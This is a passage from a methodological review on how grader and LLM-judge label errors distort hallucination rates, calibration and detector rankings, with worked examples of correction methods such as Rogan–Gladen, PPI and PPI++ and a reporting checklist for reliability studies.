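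If they are right, the probe partly detects what makes a MedQA option wrong, not only what makes a medical claim false. The paper's shuffled-label control can't exclude this. Training on shuffled labels reduced the AUROC to 0.488, which the paper presents as confirmation that the original signal is about correctness. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every property of the answers, including any that come from the exam writers' habits. The control therefore shows that the probe needed real labels, but not which property of the answers it learned from them.

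The probes also tended to reject correct statements containing a negation, so grammar affected the score. On 84 questions that patients posted online, AUROC was 0.695 and 0.680 for the two larger models, but 0.606 and 0.542 for the smaller ones. The larger models' probes therefore work to some extent on text not written by exam writers or language models.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic about transfer. It says probes fail on new data partly because of answer length, phrasing and benchmark quirks, but finds a correctness signal that transfers once researchers address these and use small non-linear probes. These probes beat linear ones by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on familiar data and led in five of six tests on unfamiliar data. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a general signal, since the labels or the classifier could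 be the cause.

### Whether the model knows that it is wrong

A high score on sound labels shows that a probe can predict correctness from the model's activations. It does not settle whether the model itself "knows" what is correct, because the probe has had training that the model's ordinary output has not. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On science questions, GPT-J's probe was right 88.6% of the time and the model's own answers were right 84.1% of the time. On a set of true and false claims, the figures were 71.0% and 50.4%.

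Such gaps had led some researchers to suggest that models lie. Liu and colleagues found that the probes did better largely because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions. On two of the three datasets, it was rare for the probe to be confidently right while the model's answer was confidently wrong. This was more common on the true/false claims, but the probe also made more errors there. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own output became more accurate than the probe on two of the datasets, so part of the original gap came from the probe's extra training.

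Newer models' own confidence can sometimes predict correctness as well as a probe does. For the two larger models in the medical study, asking the model whether an answer was correct and taking the probability of "Yes" gave about the same AUROC as the probe. For simple arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for its probe.

Liu and colleagues point out that even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing what the model does. According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Ferrando and colleagues did this with directions that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar people and things, and could make a model refuse a question or invent an answer. This is good evidence that models use information about whether a subject is familiar, but much weaker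 evidence that they can detect when a particular answer about a familiar subject is wrong.

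## Checking whether a finding comes from its labels

Authors can test a finding for label problems before publishing it, and reviewers can ask for the same tests. They first need to agree on what would count as a failure.

A finding is an artifact of its labels if correcting every label to match the study's stated criterion would make the finding disappear or change enough to matter. It isn't an artifact just because another criterion would give a different number. Suppose a study correctly reports that 99% of a model's answers contain a claim missing from the reference. That result stands even if only 51% of the answers contain a falsehood. The 99% would be an artifact if the study had presented it as the share of answers containing a falsehood.

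### 1. Rescore the same outputs with other labels

The researcher keeps the model's answers and the scores under study fixed and replaces only the labels, so any change in the result comes from the labels.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, did this for an earlier study's finding that asking models for an explanation and a fix, as well as a verdict, made them reject many more correct programs. Six models judged whether short programs met a written requirement, using either a prompt that asked only for a verdict or the longer prompt. Farrag scored the verdicts against the labels released with the programs, then against labels audited with stronger tests, and then against labels adjudicated by comparing programs with their requirements.

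| Labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 (3.4 to 7.4) |
| Audited | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 (4.0 to 6.7) |
| Adjudicated | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 (1.1 to 3.2) |

The first row covers only Python programs and the others add Java, so the two differences of 5.4 aren't strictly comparable. The longer prompt raises rejections under all three sets of labels, so the direction of the finding holds. Its size is much less certain, because between the last two rows the difference falls by more than half and the rejection rates fall by almost two-thirds.

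Many of the programs labeled correct were faulty. Farrag examined the programs that reviewers had rejected under the longer prompt and found 39 more that were defective. A reviewer had named the defect in 29 of them. The adjudicated rates are probably a little too low, because this search missed most of the faulty programs that every reviewer accepted. The rates also depend on the criterion for correctness. About 29 programs fail only at a numeric limit, and counting them as correct raises the difference from 2.2 to 3.7 points. Neither figure is an artifact, provided the paper specifies which programs it counts as correct.

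The audit also found that the released test code for one benchmark, MBPP, defined its checks but never ran them, so it passed every program that loaded, including 252 that were meant to be buggy. Running a grader on a few answers known to be wrong takes minutes and would catch this.

Human labels under the stated criterion are the best replacement labels. Researchers who have none often use a second model judge, but this gives weaker evidence. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges reconsider 4,000 comparisons in which a person had picked the better of two answers. Each judge's ranking of nine systems was then compared with the human ranking, and the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order). Two inexpensive judges from different companies agreed on all 23 pairs of systems for which people had a clear preference,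 and both were wrong about the same pair. A third judge reached a conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only 7. Requiring it to agree with one of the others removed most of its mistakes but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. These labels record preferences, not correctness, but the same problem applies because two judges can agree either when both are right or when they share a bias.

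*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and judges like JEV also share errors, so choosing a very different kind of judge may not help. Swapping judges within one family is an even weaker check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe's AUROC moved only from 0.910 to 0.923 when Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as annotator. The result evidently doesn't depend on one annotator's random errors, but it could still depend on mistakes that both Claude models make.

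### 2. Estimate the grader's errors for each model

Suppose a grader gives two models hallucination rates of 22% and 26%. The first model writes short answers, and a human check finds that the grader falsely rejects 5% of its correct ones. The second writes long answers, and the grader falsely rejects 10% of its correct ones. It falsely accepts 5% of the wrong answers from both. Correcting each rate with that model's own *r* and *a* gives

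$$\frac{0.22-0.05}{1-0.05-0.05}=0.189\qquad\frac{0.26-0.10}{1-0.05-0.10}=0.188$$

Both models hallucinate in about 19% of their answers, so the 4-point difference came from the grader.

Using one false rejection rate for both models would have hidden this. With the average rate of 7.5%, the corrected rates are 16.6% and 21.1%. The false difference grows from 4 to 4.6 points, because applying the same correction to both models divides the difference by 1 − *a* − *r*.

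A bad judge can make this much worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying a shared correction to both models widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge could hardly tell right from wrong in Gemma's answers, where 1 − *a* − *r* was only 0.09. For Qwen's answers it was 0.38, and dividing 12.7 by 0.38 gives the 33 points. Correcting each model separately brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the interval was more than 100 points wide, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

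Fiedler recommends comparing 1 − *a* − *r* between models before sharing a correction. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, and the difference in 1 − *a* − *r* was within sampling error. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

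Better judges also reject correct answers from some models more often than from others. Valjakka and colleagues' error counts for GPT-5-mini with the correctness prompt imply that it rejected 6% of Gemma's correct answers, 9% of Llama's and 22% of Mistral's.

This step takes a fair number of human labels. If people had checked 200 correct answers from each model in the worked example, sampling error in *r* alone would leave the corrected difference uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. The check would show that the grader's errors could explain the 4-point difference, but not that the two models are equally good.

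### 3. Add a trivial baseline

A baseline such as answer length can be computed without checking any facts. If it scores about as well as the method under study, the method may be using the same shortcut. A good baseline score doesn't prove that the labels are bad, since wrong answers sometimes really are longer. The researcher should score the baseline under both sets of labels from the first step. If length scores well only under the original labels, a method can get credit under those labels just for tracking length.

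Baselines can also reveal problems that relabelling would not fix. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors, two of which reached an AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval. A simple measure of word similarity, which used nothing from inside the model, reached 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute these scores to prompts that contained both the correct and the invented answer. When the model wrote its own answers instead, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

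That fall is better evidence than the 0.98, because the paper's baseline compares the invented answer with the reference answer, which a detector isn't supposed to have. A fair baseline would use only the inputs available to the detector.

### 4. Test whether the errors follow the score

A grader with low error rates can still mislead if its errors are concentrated in certain kinds of answers. To check this for a hallucination detector, a researcher can take the truly correct answers in the validation sample and measure how well the detector's score separates those the grader rejected from those it accepted. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the wrongly rejected answers don't tend to score higher or lower than the accepted ones. The researcher can check false acceptances by running the same test on the truly wrong answers.

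To test a choice between confidence rules, a researcher can use the permutation test that Feng and colleagues applied to a five-level judge. The researcher groups the answers by dataset, answering model and human label, then many times over shuffles the judge's scores within each group and chooses the best rule again. If the shuffled scores rarely lead to the same wrong choice, that choice depended on which answers the judge scored wrongly.

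For example, suppose rule A gives four correct answers a confidence of 0.9 each, while rule B gives three of them 0.9 and the fourth 0.4. Rule A has the better Brier score. If the grader wrongly rejects the fourth answer, rule B scores better. If the grader instead rejects any one of the other three, rule A still scores better. Rule B therefore wrongly comes out ahead in one of the four possible placements of the grader's error, or 25%.

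The five-level judge's wrong choice for Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA answers remained in only 8.2% of the shuffles, so the same errors would usually have been harmless on other, similar answers. Two graders that used a different judging model also made wrong choices on this group, but theirs remained in 46% and 100% of the shuffles, so the placement of their errors mattered much less. The group had only 20 answers, and no shuffle changed any grader's choice when all the pilot answers were pooled, so these percentages are better as an illustration of the method than as evidence of how often placement matters.

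The test doesn't identify what the errors correlate with. A researcher who suspects length can add it to the grouping, so that scores move only between answers of similar length. If the wrong choice then survives much more often, length probably explains it.

### 5. Count the labels that would reverse the result

*Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) defines the fragility index, a measure used in medical research, as the smallest number of outcomes that must change to reverse a result's statistical significance. Reliability researchers can apply the same measure to labels by counting changed labels instead of changed outcomes.

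Suppose each model in the worked example answered 1,000 separate questions, so the grader flagged 220 answers from the first and 260 from the second. Relabelling 3 of the second model's flagged answers as correct makes the difference non-significant under a standard two-proportion test. Relabelling 41 leaves the second model with fewer flagged answers than the first. The researcher can compare these counts with the expected number of grader errors. At the measured error rates, the grader wrongly flagged about 81 answers from the second model and 41 from the first, and those 40 extra errors account for the whole difference between the models.

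For Brier scores, the identity for label errors gives the number of wrong labels needed to reverse a comparison, because each one shifts the comparison by 2/*n* times the gap between the two confidences. In the pilot by Feng and colleagues, the rules chosen by exact match scored 0.103 worse than stated confidence on 141 answers. With a typical gap of 50 points, 15 false rejections would be enough to make the rules look better, and exact match made 48.

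A result can be correct even if changing a few labels would overturn it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 2 of 57,477 human preferences changed the top-ranked model in a chatbot arena. Excluding the runner-up's contests raised that number to 38, so much of the fragility came from a near tie. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that altering under 1% of comparisons could also change the top model. Both studies searched for the most damaging changes, which random grading mistakes would rarely produce.

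Alexander and colleagues propose a count based on more typical cases. It is the smallest number of units for which more than half of all sets of that size contain changes that would reverse the result. This count suits errors scattered at random. If the permutation test shows that errors vary with the score, the original worst-case count may be more realistic.

### 6. Repeat on fresh questions

The first five checks reuse the answers that produced the finding, so a finding that arose by chance in that sample can pass them all. Before collecting labels for new questions, the researcher should settle on the criterion, the grader's prompt and the statistic.

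Repeating a study may support only part of its finding. When Feng and colleagues repeated their pilot, exact match again made the fitted corrections look better than they were, but most of the harm measured with human labels disappeared.

### Which claims are most exposed

| Claim | Label errors that threaten it | Label errors that leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute rate | Any surplus of false rejections or false acceptances, especially false rejections when hallucinations are rare | Errors of both kinds that cancel |
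| A difference between models | Error rates that differ between the models | Equal error rates, which shrink the difference but keep its direction if *a* + *r* is below 1 |
| A ranking of methods on the same answers | Errors that follow one method's scores | Errors unrelated to the scores, if the gaps are large enough |
| A level of calibration | Any error that changes measured accuracy at a given confidence | Errors that cancel at every level of confidence |
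| Near-perfect accuracy | False acceptances, which can create it, and false rejections, which can hide it | False rejections alone, if measured accuracy is still near-perfect |

An absolute rate can be badly wrong while the order of the models is right. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with the support prompt gave hallucination rates of 79%, 81% and 99% for Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The human figures were far lower, at 38%, 45% and 51%, but in the same order. Llama-3-8B with the correctness prompt gave 22%, 21% and 13%, which reverses the order, because it accepted far more wrong answers from Mistral than from the other two.

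Label errors affect low rates the most. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether different reviewers' criticisms of a paper were similar. Before correction, it rated about 5% to 8% of pairs as similar when they included a human reviewer, and 20% when both reviewers were AIs. Correcting for the judge's measured error rates lowers 5% to about 2% but leaves 20% unchanged. The paper's conclusions held either way, since pairs of AI reviewers were still similar far more often than pairs that included a human. However, the paper applied the same correction to every type of pair, which assumes that the judge was equally accurate on each.

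Rankings can stay the same despite many label changes if the competitors' scores are far apart. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared preferences from experts and crowdworkers. Even where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of items, yet their rankings of six models were identical. Jha estimates that switching groups had a 28% chance of moving at least one model, and that the chance would be 86% with ten models spread over the same range. A stable ranking of a few widely spaced detectors is therefore weak evidence that a crowded leaderboard would also be stable.

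Calibration levels depend on the choice of label about as much as absolute rates do, and often more than rankings do. In Kim and Kang's experiment, a stricter grader could change an ECE comparison far more than it changed AUROC.

Claims of near-perfect performance need the cleanest labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of fifteen benchmarks that researchers considered nearly solved. On most of them, bad labels caused more than half of the models' apparent failures, but the rest included real failures, which researchers would have missed if they had dismissed the last few errors as noise.

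A near-perfect score on imperfect labels is suspicious. If 5% of the "correct" labels and 5% of the "incorrect" labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, even a perfect detector has an expected AUROC of only 0.95. A detector that reliably scores 0.99 on those labels must be predicting some of the grader's mistakes.

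## Correcting for label error and reporting it

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a hallucination rate using a grader's *r* and *a*. These are estimates from a limited number of human labels, so the corrected rate needs a wider interval than the raw one.

### An interval for a corrected rate

Suppose a judge flags 30% of 1,000 answers as hallucinations. On 200 other answers labelled by people, it rejected 15 of the 100 correct ones and accepted 10 of the 100 wrong ones. Its false rejection rate *r* is therefore 0.15 and its false acceptance rate *a* is 0.10, which gives a corrected hallucination rate of 20%.

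The usual 95% interval for the raw rate runs from 27% to 33%. It is narrow because 1,000 answers is a large sample, but it estimates how often the judge flags an answer, not how often the model hallucinates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with *r* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.3 and found that such intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values.

Their own interval uses the delta method, which works out how far the corrected rate moves when each input changes slightly. In the example, if *r* is one point higher, the corrected rate falls by 1.07 points. If *a* is one point higher, it rises by only 0.27 points. Squaring these effects, multiplying each by the sampling variance of its input and adding them up gives

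$$\text{Var}(\hat e)=\frac{1}{(1-a-r)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-e)^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{n_c}+e^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_w}\right]$$

where *n* is the number of judged answers, and *n_c* and *n_w* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that people labelled. The three terms in the brackets are 0.000210, 0.000816 and 0.000036. The standard error is then √0.001062/0.75 = 0.043, and the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 29%, three times as wide as the raw one.

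| Sample | Size | Share of the variance | Half-width of the interval if this sample were four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged answers | 1,000 | 20% | 7.9 points |
| Human-labelled correct answers | 100 | 77% | 5.5 points |
| Human-labelled wrong answers | 100 | 3% | 8.4 points |

The half-width is now 8.5 points, and judging a million answers instead of 1,000 would still leave it at 7.6 points. Only more labelled correct answers would narrow it much. The labelled wrong answers would matter most if the model hallucinated in most of its answers.

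The simple formula can be unreliable in small samples, so Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the judged answers. They also shift the interval's centre slightly. In the example, their full formula gives an interval of 10% to 28%.

### Dividing the human labels

Because the two groups of labelled answers matter unequally, Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the labelling budget unequally. The researcher first labels a small pilot, for instance 10 correct and 10 wrong answers, to get rough values of *r* and *a*. The remaining labels then bring the totals close to the ratio

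$$\frac{n_w}{n_c}\approx\frac{\text{share flagged}}{\text{share passed}}\sqrt{\frac{a}{r}}$$

Here that ratio is (0.30/0.70) × √(0.10/0.15) = 0.35, which gives 148 correct and 52 wrong answers out of 200. The half-width falls from 8.5 to 7.5 points with no extra labels.

Nobody knows which answers are correct until a person has labelled them, so finding 100 wrong answers by random sampling would take about 500 labels when 20% of answers are wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain about 160 correct and 40 wrong answers and give a half-width of 7.4 points. For a model that is usually right, random sampling is therefore about as good as the recommended split, although comparing it with a sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers makes it look much worse than it is.

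A random sample of 200 human labels can also estimate the hallucination rate without a judge. At a true rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 5.5 points, which is narrower than the interval for the corrected rate from 1,000 judged answers. Lee and colleagues derive how low a judge's error rates must be for it to be worth using in this way. If *r* and *a* are equal, both must be below about 15% even when half of the answers are correct, and below about 11% when 80% are. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

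Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, reached a similar result on MMLU-Pro's exam questions. Eight models judged one another's answers, and only 6 of the 56 pairings would need fewer human labels to correct the judge's verdicts than to check a random sample. No pairing would on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. A judge's agreement with the answer key was a poor guide to whether correction would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as direct checking. When most answers are right, a judge can agree with the key most of the time and still accept many of the wrong ones.

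These judges saw the question and the options but not the right answer. A judge with a reliable reference answer should do better. Both comparisons also use the human labels only to estimate *r* and *a*, which discards some of the information in them.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels more fully. It takes the judge's average over many answers and subtracts the judge's mean error on a random human-labelled sample. It needs no separate estimates of *r* and *a*. Suppose people find hallucinations in 40 of 200 answers and the judge flags 60 of the same 200. The judge's rate is 10 percentage points too high, so if it flags 30% of the other 1,000 answers, the estimate is 20%.

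A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight λ to give the judge:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the human-labelled average alone. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, and here it is 0.48. The table compares the methods using the same 200 randomly sampled human labels and 1,000 further judged answers.

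| Method | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Correction with *r* and *a* | 7.4 points |
| PPI | 5.7 points |
| Human labels alone | 5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 4.4 points |

Ordinary PPI does slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because it gives the judge too much weight. To match PPI++ without the judge, people would have to label about 310 answers, so the judge saves about 110 labels. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the researcher would lose very little.

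Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI always has a smaller variance than error-rate correction in large samples if the judge is imperfect but better than chance and the labelled answers are a random subset of the same data. They also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, a random 10% of the comparisons kept their human labels, and the researchers repeated the split 1,000 times. A 90% interval should contain the true win rate in about 90% of the splits.

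| Method | Width of the 90% interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 points | about 90% |
| PPI | 35–44 points | slightly above 90% |
| Correction with *r* and *a* | 76–96 points | 100% |

An interval 76 points wide is valid but almost uninformative. The correction produced such a wide interval because the judges were weak, with 1 − *a* − *r* between 0.14 and 0.46. The raw verdicts were worse in another way, because their intervals never contained the true win rate for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

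The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to use the human labels alone. Each split kept only 41 to 49 of them, enough for a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide. These judges therefore seem to have added nothing, and PPI++ did best mainly because it relied on them least. PPI++ is still the best default when people can label a random sample of the answers under study, but a researcher should report the human-only interval next to the PPI++ interval.

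### When error rates carry over

Correction with *r* and *a* can reuse old labels when only the model's accuracy has changed. Suppose the 200 labelled answers came from an earlier model that hallucinated 40% of the time, and the judge's *r* and *a* are the same for both models. The judge would have flagged 45% of the earlier model's answers, so its mean error was 5 points. For a new model with a true rate of 20%, the judge flags 30%. Subtracting the old mean error gives 25%, while the formula with *r* and *a* gives the correct 20%. Lee and colleagues compared five estimators in a simulation where accuracy differed between the labelled sample and the test data, and only the error-rate correction remained unbiased.

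The correction works only if the judge treats equally correct answers the same way. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a correction can fail on a new model even with identical prompts, because the new model may write answers of a different style or length. GPT-5-mini's uneven false rejection rates in the study by Valjakka and colleagues are an example.

Changing the questions can do the same. *SCOPE* (2026) sets a confidence threshold for a judge so that at most 10% of the verdicts it keeps are wrong. When the threshold came from RewardBench, an easier benchmark, the error rate on harder ones was as high as 20%. A threshold from a harder benchmark was too strict on RewardBench, with error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%. Thresholds transferred successfully between two benchmarks of similar difficulty.

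If the researcher knows what changes the judge's error rates, it can help to group answers by that factor and correct each group separately. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of correct short answers and 25% of correct long ones, and the labelled sample contains equal numbers of each, so the overall *r* is 15%. A new model writes long answers 80% of the time and hallucinates in 20% of answers of either length. With *a* = 0.10, the judge flags 34.8% of its answers. Using the overall *r* gives a corrected rate of 26.4%, but correcting short and long answers separately and then combining the results gives the true rate of 20%. Lee and colleagues suggest this extension, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has a stratified method for the same purpose.

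It is safest to label some answers from every new model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tests whether the old correction's mean error on such a sample is zero. If it isn't, the method either recalibrates or makes no claim about the model's absolute score. However, a small sample can miss sizable differences between models. With 100 correct answers from each of two models and an *r* near 15%, the two values of *r* must differ by about 10 percentage points before the difference can be distinguished from sampling error.

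Fresh labels don't guarantee a good estimate either. In Fiedler's biology comparison, where Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, PPI++ with separate labels for each model estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other. Both estimates correctly favoured Gemma, unlike the raw verdicts, but the interval for the first (5.9 to 23.7 points) excluded the true difference. The estimates were probably similar because both relied on the same human-labelled sample, which may have favoured Gemma by chance.

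### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Choi and colleagues work out what happens when annotators make mistakes too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, and annotators miss 20% of these and wrongly flag 2% of the other 800. They will mark 160 + 16 = 176 answers as hallucinations, a rate of 17.6%.

Now take the judge with *r* = 0.15 and *a* = 0.10, and suppose its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. Measured against their labels, it appears to have *r* = 0.186 and *a* = 0.168. It looks worse than it is because some of its correct verdicts count as errors. Putting these values into the correction gives

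$$\frac{0.30-0.186}{1-0.168-0.186}=0.176$$

The correction has reproduced the annotators' rate of 17.6%, not the true rate of 20%. Labelling more answers in the same way would only narrow the interval around 17.6%.

Researchers can apply the same correction to human annotators' labels. If annotators are known to miss 20% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct answers, an observed error rate of 0.176 gives a corrected rate of (0.176 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.02) = 0.20. Those two rates have to come from a more carefully checked sample, such as one that experts have adjudicated, and their uncertainty widens the interval around the corrected rate. If the annotators' reliability is unknown, researchers generally can't determine the true rate from one label per answer.

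The correction also assumes that people and the judge make unrelated mistakes. If both accept the same plausible falsehoods, the judge will look more accurate than it is. This is a serious risk for long answers, where individual annotators in Cecil and Freedman's medical study found only about a fifth of the errors. For short trivia answers, careful labels with sources are probably accurate enough that the judge's errors matter more than errors in the labels.

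### When people disagree

Some disagreements between annotators have no correct resolution, such as whether "the 1960s" is an acceptable answer to a question about when something happened. A majority vote discards the fact that the annotators disagreed.

Scoring confidence against a majority label can reward overconfidence. Suppose 7 of 10 annotators accept an answer, so the majority label is "correct". A stated confidence of 100% then has a squared error of 0, and a confidence of 70% has an error of 0.09. If each annotator's verdict counts separately, the mean errors are 0.30 and 0.21, so 70% scores better. Counting verdicts separately makes more sense if the confidence is meant to predict whether a person will accept the answer. Even the best forecast then has an error of 0.21, so a model's Brier score partly reflects how much annotators disagree about the questions.

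Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disputes. If neither holds, they note, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments instead of a single verdict. A study can keep every annotator's label, report the share of contested answers, and show the results with those answers counted each way. If 18% of answers are clear hallucinations and 4% are contested, reporting a range of 18% to 22% shows the uncertainty that a single figure of 20% would hide.

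Several model judges together can also supply a probability instead of a yes or no, but their votes need calibrating first. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, used labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each judge's vote, then adjusted the combined probability to match how often it was right. On RewardBench 2, using all 174 judges gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Weak judges can help because a judge that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once its votes are reversed.

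These results come from pairs with a known right answer, and Li calibrated on half of each dataset, which is far more labelled data than most studies have. The probability also represents uncertainty about which answer is right, so it doesn't show how people would divide on a question without one.

### ECE, AUROC and probes

Correcting a hallucination rate doesn't correct calibration or rankings computed from the same labels, because these depend on which labels are wrong.

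The Brier score is the easiest to correct because it is an average over answers, so PPI applies directly. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.21 under the judge's labels on 1,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 other answers, it is 0.22 under the judge's labels and 0.15 under human labels. The score is 0.07 higher under the judge's labels in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.21 − 0.07 = 0.14. The correction works even when the judge's errors correlate with the model's confidence, because the sample includes their effect. The same calculation works for the difference in Brier score between two confidence rules.

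For ECE, a researcher could correct each confidence group's accuracy using that group's *r* and *a*, but having people label a random sample from each group is simpler. Choi and colleagues did this to estimate GPT-5.5's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when the number of labels in each group was proportional to the group's size, and 4.6 points when every group had the same number. Proportional sampling suits overall accuracy, but it leaves few labels for checking calibration at rare confidence levels.

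Small groups also inflate ECE. If a group has 50 labels and a true accuracy of 80%, its measured accuracy is uncertain by about 11 points either way. If every group were like this, sampling error alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an expected ECE of about 0.045, so a small ECE measured this way is hard to interpret.

For AUROC, a researcher could reverse the formula for errors unrelated to the detector's scores:

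$$A=0.5+\frac{\text{measured AUROC}-0.5}{P+N-1}$$

This correction is safe only when the label errors are unrelated to the scores. In the earlier example of a grader that rejected every long answer, the length detector had a measured AUROC of 0.92, with *P* = 1 and *N* = 0.33. The formula would "correct" this to about 1.75, although the true AUROC was 0.50 and the maximum is 1. A value above 1 is obviously wrong, but a weaker correlation between errors and scores would give a wrong value that looks plausible.

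Computing AUROC from human labels alone avoids the assumption. With 160 correct and 40 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has an uncertainty of roughly ±0.07. That is precise enough to identify a detector that only tracks length, but not to separate detectors with similar AUROCs. Statisticians are working on better options, such as Zou, Witten and Williamson's extension of PPI to evaluating binary classifiers, cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

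A probe that has learned from bad labels needs to be retrained on better ones and then tested on human-labelled answers it hasn't seen, because adjusting the final score can't repair the probe.

### What to report

Valjakka and colleagues make three recommendations for question-answering benchmarks. Papers should specify whether the labels record reference support or factual correctness. If the target is factual correctness, the judge's prompt should distinguish a claim that contradicts the reference from one that is absent from it. Finally, researchers should check the grader against people who apply the intended criterion.

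Kim and Kang provide a checklist for studies that compare stated confidence with token probability. They ask researchers to report the correctness rule, the answer format, the full prompt under which they read the token probabilities, and how they combined those probabilities. Researchers should also confirm that the score and the label both refer to the model's own answer. Scoring the reference answer instead changed the ECE comparison by 0.224 on average when the model was given its original prompt, whereas changing the ECE estimator changed it by at most 0.027. Kim and Kang also recommend reporting AUROC alongside ECE and giving paired intervals for differences.

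Together with the checks above, these suggest a short list for any reliability study:

- the labelling criterion, with an example of a correct answer that adds a true detail and one that adds a false detail
- the grader's exact version, settings and full prompt, or the code for a string rule
- any threshold, and the data used to choose it
- the number of abstentions and missing verdicts, how the study counts them, and the denominator of every rate
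- how the researchers drew the validation sample, what the annotators saw, how often they disagreed and who settled disputes
- *r* and *a* as counts, separately for each model and for groups such as short and long answers
- raw and corrected results, the correction method, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes
- the main results under a second label
- the answers, scores and every label, including the annotators' original ones

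Releasing the labels may matter most, since other researchers can then apply a different criterion without rerunning the models. Fiedler also advises weakening the claim if the judge is poor or treats the models differently, instead of picking the estimator with the most favourable result.

For an invented study with the numbers used above, the paragraph might read:

> An answer counts as a hallucination if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim; true additions are allowed. The model declined 60 of 1,260 questions, and rates are shares of the 1,200 answers unless stated otherwise. ExampleJudge 2.1, run at temperature 0 with the prompt in Appendix A, gave every answer a probability of being correct, and values below 0.5, a cut-off fixed in advance, counted as hallucinations. Two annotators, who could not see the judge's verdicts, checked a random 200 answers against the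 reference and outside sources, and a third person settled the 18 on which they disagreed. The judge flagged 24 of the 160 correct answers (4 of 80 short ones and 20 of 80 long ones) and missed 4 of the 40 hallucinations (2 of 20 short ones and 2 of 20 long ones). It flagged 30% of the other 1,000 answers. The PPI++ estimate of the hallucination rate is 20% (95% interval 16% to 24%, covering sampling error in both sets of answers), or 19% of all questions. Against the human labels, detector A has an AUROC of 0.80 and detector B 0.71 (paired difference 0.09, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.16). Against the judge's labels, detector A has 0.67 and detector B 0.62. The released files contain all answers, detector scores, judge outputs and individual human labels.
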